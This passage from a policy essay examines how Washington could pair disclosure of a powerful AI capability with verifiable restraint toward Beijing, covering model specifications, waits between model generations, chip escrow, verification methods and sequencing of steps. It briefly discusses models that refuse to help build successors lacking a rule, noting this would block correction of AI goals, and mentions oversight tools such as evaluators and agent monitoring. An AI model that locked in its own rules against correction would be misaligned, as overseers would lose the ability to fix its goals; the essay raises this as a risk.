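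A broader option is a pledge never to use AI for a first strike, which Patell and Guest define as a pre-emptive attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The president could write this pledge into a national security memorandum or the military's standing rules of engagement. The pledge would have the same weakness as China's 1964 nuclear pledge, which became more convincing only after decades of restraint.

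Laws are harder to undo. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without asking Congress must report it within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would have to be worded to cover AI attacks. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI attack might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

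The rules on covert action leave a bigger gap. A president normally has to tell the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" he can tell only eight senior members, or tell the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law doesn't define. Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed number of days. It could also stop the defence secretary from waiving normal reporting on weapons that AI helped to design. Such a waiver currently limits the information to a handful of people on each committee.

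Under these laws, a restrained government would lose some speed and secrecy. An aggressive one would have to break them or win over Congress, which might well agree with it. The laws may be most useful to Beijing as a warning, because repealing a law usually takes months of public debate, and a Chinese government that saw Congress removing the limits would have time to react. Beijing would still have to trust Congress to notice a secret violation, and Congress has not enacted the recent bills to strengthen its war powers that Patell and Guest describe.

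Patell and Guest worry that announcing rules for AI weapons would suggest that such weapons were coming. This concern matters less when the rules accompany a disclosure, because the rival has just learned about the capability.

### Models that refuse

Companies describe how their models should behave in documents called *model specifications*, and train the models to follow them. Patell and Guest propose adding a requirement to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. A model trained this way would refuse to help disarm or overthrow a foreign government.

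The wording would cause trouble. In the Shanghai Communiqué, the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Beijing could therefore argue that a model that respects sovereignty must refuse to help Taiwan defend itself, which Washington would not accept.

A restrained government would give up almost nothing by adopting the rule, and an aggressive one would only have to take the trouble to remove it. Anybody who has a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can undo this kind of training cheaply. Beijing could test the public version by asking it for forbidden help, but it would worry about the version inside the Pentagon. The US government could audit any removal of the rule, limit who may use the altered model and publish changes to the specification. These steps would give officials more chances to object, but Beijing would see only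 the published changes.

A more ambitious version is a *foreclosure guarantee*, which would make domination impossible, not just forbidden. American models would either lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them, no matter who asked. But an AI system that is good at science can also help design weapons, so the guarantee might have to block a lot of research that would be useful to the restrained country as well.

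The guarantee would also have to cover later models. Each model could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same rule, but then people might be unable to correct a badly chosen rule. Being able to correct an AI system's goals is one of the main protections against accidents, so a rule meant to reassure China could make AI more dangerous for everybody.

### A wait between generations

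In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law to slow this down by making companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own is only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models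 lie ahead. The waits would then total 84 days, and the real delay would probably be shorter because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If each generation took 90 days and research stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would add 16% to the cycle and a 75-day wait would add 83%. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the same waits would add 47% and 250%.

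The wait would address one of Beijing's worst fears, an American AI that improves itself at runaway speed. But China would remain exposed to the models that already exist, and the wait wouldn't restrict how the US government used them.

Any government that waits loses some income and part of its lead. An aggressive government values the lead more, so waiting long enough for China to catch up would be good evidence of restraint. But Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls. He also supports three bills on chips and argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A Chinese official could conclude that Washington can slow down safely only because China stays behind.

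Anthropic can end its own wait at any time, but a legal requirement would be harder to end. To check compliance, Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with much the same access as employees, similar to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. In October METR, an American nonprofit, agreed to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding was awkward for a company promising to slow down, so its publication suggests that METR can be independent. But Beijing would have to trust an American organisation or send its own evaluators, who would see many of the company's secrets.

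### Chips as a deposit

Patell and Guest also suggest using computing power as a deposit, or *escrow*. The United States would place many AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could still use them, whereas a state that gets an ordinary deposit back on a fixed date can wait and misbehave afterwards.

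Keeping AI chips abroad as a deposit would raise a restrained government's costs and the risk that somebody would steal its models. An aggressive government would face the same costs and risk, and would also lose the chips if it attacked. To keep deterring an attack, the deposit would have to grow along with American computing power. If the United States put 40% of its AI chips abroad and then doubled its total every year without adding to the deposit, only 10% would be abroad after two years.

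If the United States placed AI chips in another country as a form of restraint, Chinese inspectors could easily count the chips there, but not the ones elsewhere. An aggressive United States might also take the chips back by force. The host country could destroy them at the first sign of an attack on China, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once to recover them. But the chips might no longer matter if AI had already designed a decisive weapon.

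A related idea is *automatic degradation*, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The switch would not harm a government that held back from striking first, unless it went off by mistake. But during a war, China would have good reason to fake evidence of a first strike in order to shut down American defences, so the Pentagon seems very unlikely to agree to install one.

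### Weapons that cannot strike first

An *active shield*, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1987, is a weapon locked so that it works only after the other side has attacked. To be reassured, China would need to know that each weapon had this lock, that the United States wasn't building replacements without it, and that locked weapons made up most of the American arsenal.

The lock would also have to detect whether an attack was happening. An American government planning a first strike would try to make its own weapons falsely detect a Chinese attack, and China would try to hide a real one from them. In negotiations, each side might argue for criteria it secretly knew how to fool.

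A lock that depends only on its location would be simpler. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. But a missile that disables itself in Chinese airspace can't retaliate against China either. Location locks would therefore suit drones or missile interceptors better than the weapons that deter a nuclear attack.

Even a missile shield that nobody could fool might frighten China, as Reagan's missile defence programme worried Moscow. The United States could attack by other means, then use the shield to stop the few Chinese missiles that survived.

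Active shields would take away some of a restrained government's military options and could fail when it needed them, but they would ruin an aggressive government's plan if they covered enough of the arsenal. To undo them, a government would have to build new weapons, which takes time and might be visible.

The closest existing technology is the *permissive action link*, a lock that stops people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It can stop a rogue officer but not a government that has decided to attack.

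### What the stronger side could share

In the 1960s, American ideas about these locks reached the Soviet Union. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the US Defense Department's general counsel, described the idea publicly at an arms control conference in Michigan. Americans had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked, since a Soviet officer who fired without orders would probably be firing at the United States. They could explain the principle without handing over the design. It is unclear how much the locks the Soviets later used owed to American advice.

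AI developers could share safety methods in the same way, such as tests for deception or ways to monitor agents. Chinese engineers could check the methods by trying them, and the United States couldn't take the knowledge back. But an aggressive government would have almost as much reason to share the methods as a restrained one, because an accident in China could hurt it too. Some safety methods also make models more useful. Training with human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into commercial products.

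Defensive help would be better evidence of restraint. The United States could use its best AI to search widely used software for flaws, report every one to the software's makers and give them time to fix it. Each repair would protect Chinese banks as well as American ones, and would remove a flaw the NSA could have used to break in. An aggressive government would lose more than a restrained one, because it would give up flaws it wanted for attacks as well as for spying, and it could not undo the repairs.

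The United States might keep the most useful flaws for itself. China could look for signs of this by searching the same software with its own AI. If it found 200 flaws and the United States had already reported 190 of them, the United States would probably be reporting about 95% of the flaws China can find. If the United States had reported only 100, it would be either withholding many or missing them. This check could expose withholding on a large scale, but it wouldn't cover flaws that only the stronger American systems could find, which are the ones China has most reason to fear.

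In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a group of countries that would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and jointly keep other countries from undermining these commitments. The United States and its allies dominate the supply of advanced chips, which would give other countries a reason to join. Unless China could join on acceptable terms, it would probably see the group as another attempt to hold it back.

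Benefits can make racing less attractive if the rival would lose them by racing. In the earlier example, a rival raced because it expected to lose 24 by waiting and 15 by racing. If racing also meant losing benefits worth 10, its expected loss from racing would rise to 25, and it would wait.

The giver therefore has to be able to cut off the benefits, but that makes the rival reluctant to depend on them. China has seen Washington block and restore chip sales within a few months. Online access to a model is easier to withdraw than chips, and it leaves less behind than the training and reactors that Atoms for Peace provided, but the recipient could still use the model's answers to train its own model. The giver gives up about as much by sharing whatever its intentions are, so sharing may give a rival a reason to wait without showing that the giver is restrained.

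### Inspections that reveal too much

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had some reason to believe this, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The office in charge of hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate one without learning about the other. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

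Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe a *transparency–security trade-off* in arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. In some cases no level of inspection meets both conditions.

A simplified version of their model, which ignores the difference between present and future gains, shows how demanding inspections may have to be. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state that might cheat. A secret programme costs 2 and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the next inspection. If success is worth 50, cheating brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8. The state loses the agreement if inspectors catch the programme before it succeeds, or if it succeeds and the other side finds out as a result. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors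 have a 75% chance of catching an unfinished programme, because the expected loss is then also (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) × 10 = 8.

If success were worth only 30, a 25% chance of detection would be enough. Suppose inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal where to attack the state. An agreement would then be possible with the smaller prize but not with the larger one. Inspections therefore have to be more thorough when AI could bring more power.

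AI is also hard to limit by agreement because, like the aircraft Hughes left out of his 1921 naval plan, it has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that agreements are hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is deeply built into both the economy and the armed forces, and AI fits that description well.

Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor checked whether departing missiles were of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. An AI inspection could similarly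 report only whether a company had broken a rule.

Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be less risky where the press is free and civilian firms own the sites. The United States still largely meets these conditions in AI, so it could open its data centres at less risk than China could. This helps because an American disclosure creates a need to reassure China, and China would want to check American data centres. Open Skies, by contrast, required the weaker side to accept inspection as well. The American advantage will shrink if AI companies do more secret military work in the same buildings.

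### What satellites, chips and inspectors can show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A rival has to check that declared computing follows the rules and that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. They consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so their scope includes a limit on training a new model but not a single cyberattack.

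| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | New data centres, chip factories and power supplies | Unlikely to tell AI data centres from others |
| Infrared images from satellites | Buildings that give off steady heat all day | Heat doesn't reveal what the chips are doing |
| Location tracking on chips | Where a declared chip should be | Owners could tamper with it or fake the signal |
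| Power sensors in data centres | Roughly how much computing took place | Needs comparison with declared work |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches what the owner declared | Still needs technical development |
| Security features inside chips | The most detailed record of a chip's work | The rival has to trust the maker |
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records and broken rules | Depends on people talking and not lying well |

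*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the limits on satellites and location tracking, and suggests that a building's cooling equipment may be the best clue that it is a data centre.

Baker and colleagues expect security features inside chips to eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept them, because American companies design most of the chips it would want to check. Separate devices that both governments had examined would be easier to trust, and engineers could add some of them to existing chips. A small computer cluster guarded by both sides could then rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results match.

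None of these checks is ready to catch a determined cheat. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group.

A more drastic approach is to switch off any chip that inspectors can't check. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines this with on-site inspectors and measurements of power use, heat and network traffic. It would also allow an international council to disable chips remotely. That ability would reassure a rival, but anyone who gained control of it could shut down much of the American economy. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any use of such a mechanism.

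### The project that nobody declared

The owner of a data centre can show that it follows the rules by letting inspectors in. Showing that there is no secret project anywhere in the United States is harder, because the US government would have to account for every place where one might be. These include intelligence and military sites, which have the most secrets to protect and would worry the Chinese government most. Satellites can't rule out a secret project, and tracking devices help only with chips that somebody has registered.

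Inspectors could compare the number of chips they found with the number that factories had made, but small gaps would matter. If factories had shipped ten million chips to American customers and inspectors found 97% of them, 300,000 would be missing. Those chips might be broken, in transit, resold or in a secret data centre. A project could also copy a declared model and remove its restrictions. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training a new model, so the copy would be even harder to find.

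A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found something that was there. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States has a secret project. Finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 7% if Beijing thinks its checks would catch such a project 70% of the time, but only to about 19% if it thinks they would catch one 5% of the time. Before the Iraq war, American analysts thought Iraq was so good at hiding weapons that a lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them.

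Several weak checks can together make detection likely, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. Three independent checks that each have a 40% chance of detecting a secret project would together catch it 78% of the time. A hidden site with its own electricity might evade both satellites and checks of power records. Whistleblowers are a more independent check, and the United States could strengthen it by protecting employees who report a secret project to an agreed international body. An aggressive government would find it much harder to recruit staff and keep them quiet.

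### Which measures are most promising?

The ranking below combines how much each measure should reassure Beijing with how soon Washington could adopt it. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle ranks.

| Rank | Measure | Credibility | Feasibility today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting and repairing software flaws | Fairly high, but only against cyberattacks | High |
| 2 | Laws on first strikes and covert action | Moderate | Fairly low, because Congress must act |
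| 3 | A required wait, with outside evaluators | Moderate on speed, low on use | Moderate |
| 4 | Benefits that end if the rival races | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5 | Sharing safety methods | Low | High |
| 6 | Presidential limits and first-strike pledges | Low at first | High |
| 7 | Sovereignty in model specifications | Low | High |
| 8 | Chips in escrow abroad | Fairly high if the deposit is large enough | Very low |
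| 9 | Active shields | High if China can check them | Very low |
| 10 | Automatic degradation | High if nobody can fool it | Very low |

Repairing flaws comes first because it reduces the harm that even an aggressive government could do, and China can test the repairs without entering an American data centre. The encryption warnings and research of 2026 are precedents. But repairs would do nothing about AI-designed weapons, and the intelligence agencies would probably resist giving up the flaws most useful to them.

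The wait would be easier to adopt than the laws, but the laws rank higher because they deal with how the United States would use its power. Sharing safety methods ranks above the pledges because it would reduce the risk of accidents even if Beijing learned nothing about American intentions. Pledges and model specifications are easy to adopt and just as easy to abandon, so they would be more useful with a law requiring the president to announce any change.

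Patell and Guest think no single near-term measure is likely to be enough, but several together might be, especially if the rival still doubts that the United States could dominate it. The last three measures could do more on their own, but would require Washington to give up some control over its own chips or weapons. Patell and Guest consider that very unlikely today and don't assume it would be wise.

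## In what order should the steps come, and when would another strategy do better?

The same limit on AI can reassure Beijing or make it more suspicious, depending on when Washington announces it. The best-known advice on timing comes from Charles Osgood, a psychologist whose ideas researchers tested in laboratory games in the 1960s.

### Osgood's method

Osgood thought the superpowers already knew how to respond to each other, because every military move in the Cold War produced a matching one. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a disarmament group at Harvard that the same habit could reduce tension. One side would begin with a *unilateral initiative*, a peaceful step that the other side could copy. His examples included leaving some foreign bases and making the American early warning system work in both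 directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

He called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in a 1962 book. Under the rules that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes from it, a government would:

1. announce a step publicly before taking it, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension
2. invite the rival to reply in some form
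3. take the step without waiting for a promise in return
4. accept bigger risks as the rival reciprocates, and keep going for a considerable time even if it doesn't

The last rule doesn't specify when to give up. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) describes steps small enough for the United States to reverse with little loss if the other side doesn't respond. A government could combine this approach with the rule by keeping its first step in place for a while without enlarging it, and reversing it only if the rival takes advantage.

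GRIT avoids the problem of who goes first, but it does less to prevent cheating near the end. Bidgood, an arms control scholar who recommends the method for relations between the United States and Russia, cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival that behaves well when little is at stake may not do so later, when cheating is more tempting. With AI, the largest gain could come last, and Patell and Guest found that most signals fail in that situation. Osgood seems to have taken the danger seriously, since the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more weight on protecting the side that moves first.

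*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026) also casts doubt on small, reversible steps. Bidgood and Revill studied the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, a Soviet pause in nuclear testing in 1985 and American nuclear cuts in 1991. They advise governments that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. The Reagan administration dismissed the 1985 pause as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union seemed to have finished its own tests and could easily start again. In 1991 President Bush sent an official to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before announcing the cuts on television. Gorbachev responded with cuts of his own about a week later.

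Bidgood and Revill can't tell whether the private warning, the size of the cuts or the two leaders' good relationship made the difference. A small step, such as repairing a software flaw, can still be irreversible.

### Three possible orders

Osgood wanted each step to surprise the rival. Surprise suits a friendly gesture better than one that comes with alarming news. Washington could announce its restraint first, disclose the capability first, or do both together, and Beijing could interpret each option in at least two ways.

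| Order | A trusting interpretation | A suspicious interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint first | Washington limited itself before anyone asked | Washington is giving up something it doesn't have, or hiding something it does |
| Disclosure first | Washington is being frank about its strength | Washington is making a threat, and will offer limits only under pressure |
| Both together | Washington understands why the capability is frightening | The promise is there to make a threat look respectable |

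The biological weapons case shows how restraint can come first. President Richard Nixon gave up the weapons after American work had shown, inside the government, that they could be effective. The United States then made a public show of destroying its stocks and converting its facilities, and invited Soviet officials to visit. Some people in Moscow never believed that the United States had given up the weapons. Its restraint nevertheless helped to produce a separate treaty on biological weapons, which the two countries signed in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to violate it by secretly building an enormous weapons programme.

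Disclosing first leaves a gap in which the rival may start racing. In the earlier example, a disclosure raised China's exposure to 60, racing cost 15, and Beijing put the chance of American aggression at 40%. Suppose Beijing has already spent 6 of the 15 by the time Washington announces a limit. It can't get the 6 back, so carrying on costs only another 9. Reassurance now has to lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of aggression below 15%, instead of the original 25%.

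Announcing the demonstration and the limit together closes this gap only if Beijing can check the limit as quickly as it can believe the demonstration. Suppose the limit would cut Beijing's exposure from 60 to 35, but until inspectors report, Beijing thinks there is a 50% chance that the limit is real. It then expects to lose 19 by waiting, so it races. If it could confirm the limit immediately, it would expect to lose 14 and would hold back.

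It would therefore be safest for Washington to put the limit in force and prepare a way to check it before saying anything. It could then tell Beijing about the capability and the limit in the same private conversation and make the promise public soon afterwards.

### A package for a new cyber capability

Suppose an American laboratory finds that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of power grids, including China's, far more reliably than outsiders thought possible. The US government expects the news to get out within a year and decides to disclose it. The timetable below is hypothetical, and no government has tried anything like it.

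| When | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Preparation | The president signs the limit, and the laboratory begins reporting flaws to the makers of the equipment |
| Day 1 | Private notice | An American official tells a Chinese counterpart what the model can do, where it fails and what Washington will do next |
| Days 2 to 30 | Attested result | Scientists from both countries watch the model attack a simulated grid that China has supplied, and agree on a short public statement |
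| Days 1 to 90 | Defensive help | Makers repair the flaws, with American technical help for Chinese firms that want it |
| Day 30 | Limited restraint | The president publicly promises not to use AI against Chinese civilian power grids unless the two countries are already at war, and to give 90 days' notice before lifting the limit |
| Day 30 | Named reciprocal step | He invites China to make the same promise about American grids and to report the flaws that its own models find |
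| Day 180 | Review | Washington decides whether to enlarge the package, keep it or end it |
| Any time | Stopping rule | The limit ends if China uses a cyberattack to cut off American power |

Private notice gives Chinese leaders a month before they have to respond in public. The White House should have the public promise written on the first day in case the notice leaks. The notice should also state exactly what Washington is asking for.

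The defensive help carries a risk for the United States. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Chinese agencies could therefore learn of flaws in equipment that American utilities also use, and exploit them before the repairs are finished. Washington could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by repairing American grids at the same time. The risk makes the offer more believable, but it will also make Congress harder to persuade.

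Whether the package would be enough depends heavily on the repairs, which an aggressive government would find much harder to accept than the promise. In the earlier example, Beijing held back when its exposure fell from 60 to 45 and its estimate of aggression fell from 40% to 30%. If 90% of restrained governments would carry out the whole package, the estimate falls to 30% only if no more than 58% of aggressive ones would do the same. If 75% of aggressive governments would, the estimate falls only to about 36%, and Beijing races unless the repairs bring its exposure below 42.

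The promise takes effect whether or not China replies, but it still helps for Washington to say what reply it would like, because a vague invitation makes it easy for a rival to offer something useless and claim to have reciprocated. Bidgood and Revill recommend spelling out the scope and limits of any initiative, then showing publicly that the government has carried it out even if the rival doesn't respond.

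A review date is hard to choose because AI can advance much faster than diplomacy. The biological weapons treaty came nearly two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and Gorbachev renewed his testing pause several times without the United States pausing its own tests. If the ability to attack computers kept doubling every four months, as one 2026 estimate suggested, it would grow nearly threefold in six months and about 180-fold in thirty. A six-month review is a compromise between the time diplomacy needs and the pace of AI. The limit should also be defined by the targets it protects instead of the model it covers, so that it applies to the laboratory's later models.

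If China has replied by the time of the review, that would justify a bigger step, such as asking Congress to write the limit into law. If China has said nothing, Washington could keep the limit unchanged and review it again six months later, because silence isn't cheating and may only mean that officials in Beijing are still arguing.

The stopping rule covers actual abuse. Horowitz's 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives* describes plans in which a state that limits its own arms announces in advance what it will do if others take advantage. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into American energy and water networks. A rule that counted their presence as a violation could end the limit on its first day, so the rule should require a damaging attack. The United States should also use the incident channel to ask for an explanation before blaming Beijing. The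 repairs would remain in place even if the limit ended.

### If China discloses first

Suppose Chinese officials tell Washington about a Chinese model that can break into American power grids. Many of the same steps would apply, but China would probably find it harder to reassure the United States than the other way round.

Washington would learn that it had lost part of its lead, and it could react quickly because American companies already have the chips and the money. Suppose the United States would lose only 8 by speeding up, and the disclosure put its exposure at 40. Beijing would then have to convince Washington that the chance of Chinese aggression was below 20%. If the United States would lose 15 by speeding up, a chance below 37.5% would be enough.

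Some Americans would also have an interest in raising alarm. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat in AI comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign dangers for their own benefit. If Chinese officials briefed the White House privately, they would have to expect companies seeking government contracts to describe the model to Congress soon afterward.

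China could make one sacrifice that would mean something to American analysts. Its rule that software flaws be reported within two days can give its agencies an early look at new ones. Beijing could promise to keep flaws in foreign products from its intelligence services until the makers had fixed them. Keeping that promise would deprive an aggressive China of a steady supply of ways into American networks. Software makers could watch for violations by checking whether Chinese hackers were using flaws soon after they were reported.

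Washington should probably reply with questions first. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao argues that asking Beijing what makes its nuclear no-first-use pledge credible would be more productive than brushing the pledge aside. American officials could ask, for instance, whether a Chinese promise about power grids covered private hacking contractors and what would happen to an officer who broke it, and they would learn something even from evasive answers.

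### Other ways to handle a dangerous lead

Saying nothing is the obvious alternative, especially if China isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A dramatic American disclosure might change that view.

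Silence works only while the secret holds. Suppose disclosure paired with reassurance has a 70% chance of preventing a race, while a leak always starts one because Beijing then knows that Washington hid the capability. Silence is the better choice as long as the cumulative chance of a leak stays below 30%. If the chance is 3% each month, the cumulative chance passes 30% after about a year. Silence also gives up whatever deterrence the disclosure might have provided, although it leaves time to repair flaws and prepare a limit.

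*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a much harsher approach called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Great powers would threaten to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving a rival dominance. The sabotage would involve secretly spoiling training runs or, if necessary, physically damaging data centres. The attraction of this approach is that it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. A follow-up paper by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argues that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the paper doesn't consider whether a state could earn that trust by demonstrating restraint.

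Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, doubts that the threat is believable. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia. Rendall and colleagues cite disagreement among analysts over whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. If sabotage did become the accepted policy, a disclosure would be far more dangerous, because it might convince the rival that it was time to attack.

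Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), aims to make the United States harder to hurt, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It recommends strengthening the American AI industry against disruption and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Its great advantage is that it protects the United States whatever China intends. However, it does much less to ease Beijing's fears, and might add to them, as Reagan's missile shield added to Moscow's.

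Mazarr proposes combining resilience with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and Washington would show restraint in how it used new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI and protect its society against accidents and misuse. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* similarly examines steps each country could take to reduce the other's suspicions.

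Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and through many small advances, so that no single moment allows one country to dominate. If he is right, governments will have many modest disclosures to make rather than a single terrifying one, and could pair each with a modest limit, much as Osgood recommended. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change this. The weak point in his plan is continued investment, which Beijing could easily see as racing even though Washington would see it as a precaution.

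A negotiated limit on AI development would deal with the race directly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to explore how shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. These dangers include misuse and misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues see two serious obstacles to a limit: governments may refuse the monitoring it would need, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if a broader agreement failed.

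Some American analysts oppose any negotiated limit on AI. In the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg call AI arms control a "disastrous mistake". In the same issue, Madelyn Creedon and four co-authors, writing about nuclear weapons, argue that Russia won't negotiate seriously over its shorter-range weapons until the United States deploys new ones. They admit they have little idea what would bring China to the table. Pairing disclosure with reassurance might help bring China in, since the United States renounced biological weapons before the treaty banning them, and this made the treaty easier to negotiate.

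| Strategy | When it would probably do better than pairing |
|---|---|
| Silence | The secret is likely to hold until the capability no longer matters |
| Threatened sabotage | A rival is close to dominance, and a limited attack could stop it without starting a war |
| Resilience | The rival is hostile and nothing Washington says will change that |
| Mutual restraint | AI advances gradually, with no single alarming capability to disclose |
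| Negotiated limit | Both governments fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other, and each can check what the other does |

Some of these strategies can be combined. Repairing software makes both countries more resilient, and a government could stay silent for a time before pairing disclosure with reassurance. Threatened sabotage fits least well, because a government can hardly reassure a rival while preparing to wreck its data centres.

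### Objections to pairing

Critics of reassurance worry that it rewards an aggressive rival. Creedon and her co-authors warn against *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that Russian and Chinese leaders see the world as Americans do. Chinese leaders could see weakness in a limit that Americans consider generous. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would restrain itself for its own benefit, because a preventive war would do the country terrible harm even if it won. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war.

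That is a good answer if restraint makes war less likely. Restraint may not deter a determined aggressor, and the United States would have given up some useful options. The package above limits the harm by offering China protection without giving it a weapon. Repairing China's power grid wouldn't help anyone attack Los Angeles, but it would leave Washington with less leverage in a crisis over Taiwan.

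A harder objection to answer is that pairing reveals that something alarming exists. Even a disclosure paired with a limit can be worse than silence, so Washington should have a separate reason to disclose, such as a likely leak or a threat it needs to deter, before it starts designing the reassurance.

A president also can't bind the next one, but a successor couldn't undo the repairs and would have to give 90 days' notice before openly lifting the limit. That notice would protect China almost as well as a permanent promise if China could put its own precautions in place within 90 days, but it would be worth little if China needed two years. Patell and Guest add that regular talks can show whether the other government's aims are changing. A president could still break the promise in secret.

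A laboratory can publish a result in an afternoon, but the AI talks took about four months to start after the Beijing summit. The government could prepare by agreeing on a standard package with the main laboratories in advance, leaving only the details of the capability to fill in. Laboratories could also begin reporting flaws without waiting for either government. If a laboratory published early, the president could announce the limit the same day, provided his staff had already written it and the armed forces had agreed to it.

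### When pairing fails

Pairing disclosure with reassurance can't work on a rival that wants the lead for its own sake. Horowitz criticised supporters of unilateral initiatives for treating the Cold War as a product of fear when the two sides also had conflicting national interests. He also expected arms factory workers to resist disarmament because their jobs depended on the arms race.

Fear of the United States is only one reason for China's plan to lead the world in AI, and the earlier example shows how quickly ambition can outweigh reassurance. If speeding up its AI programme also brought China economic gains worth 12, racing would leave it only 3 worse off overall. With an exposure of 60, it would then race unless it put the chance of American aggression below 5%. If the gains were worth more than 15, it would race even if it trusted the United States completely.

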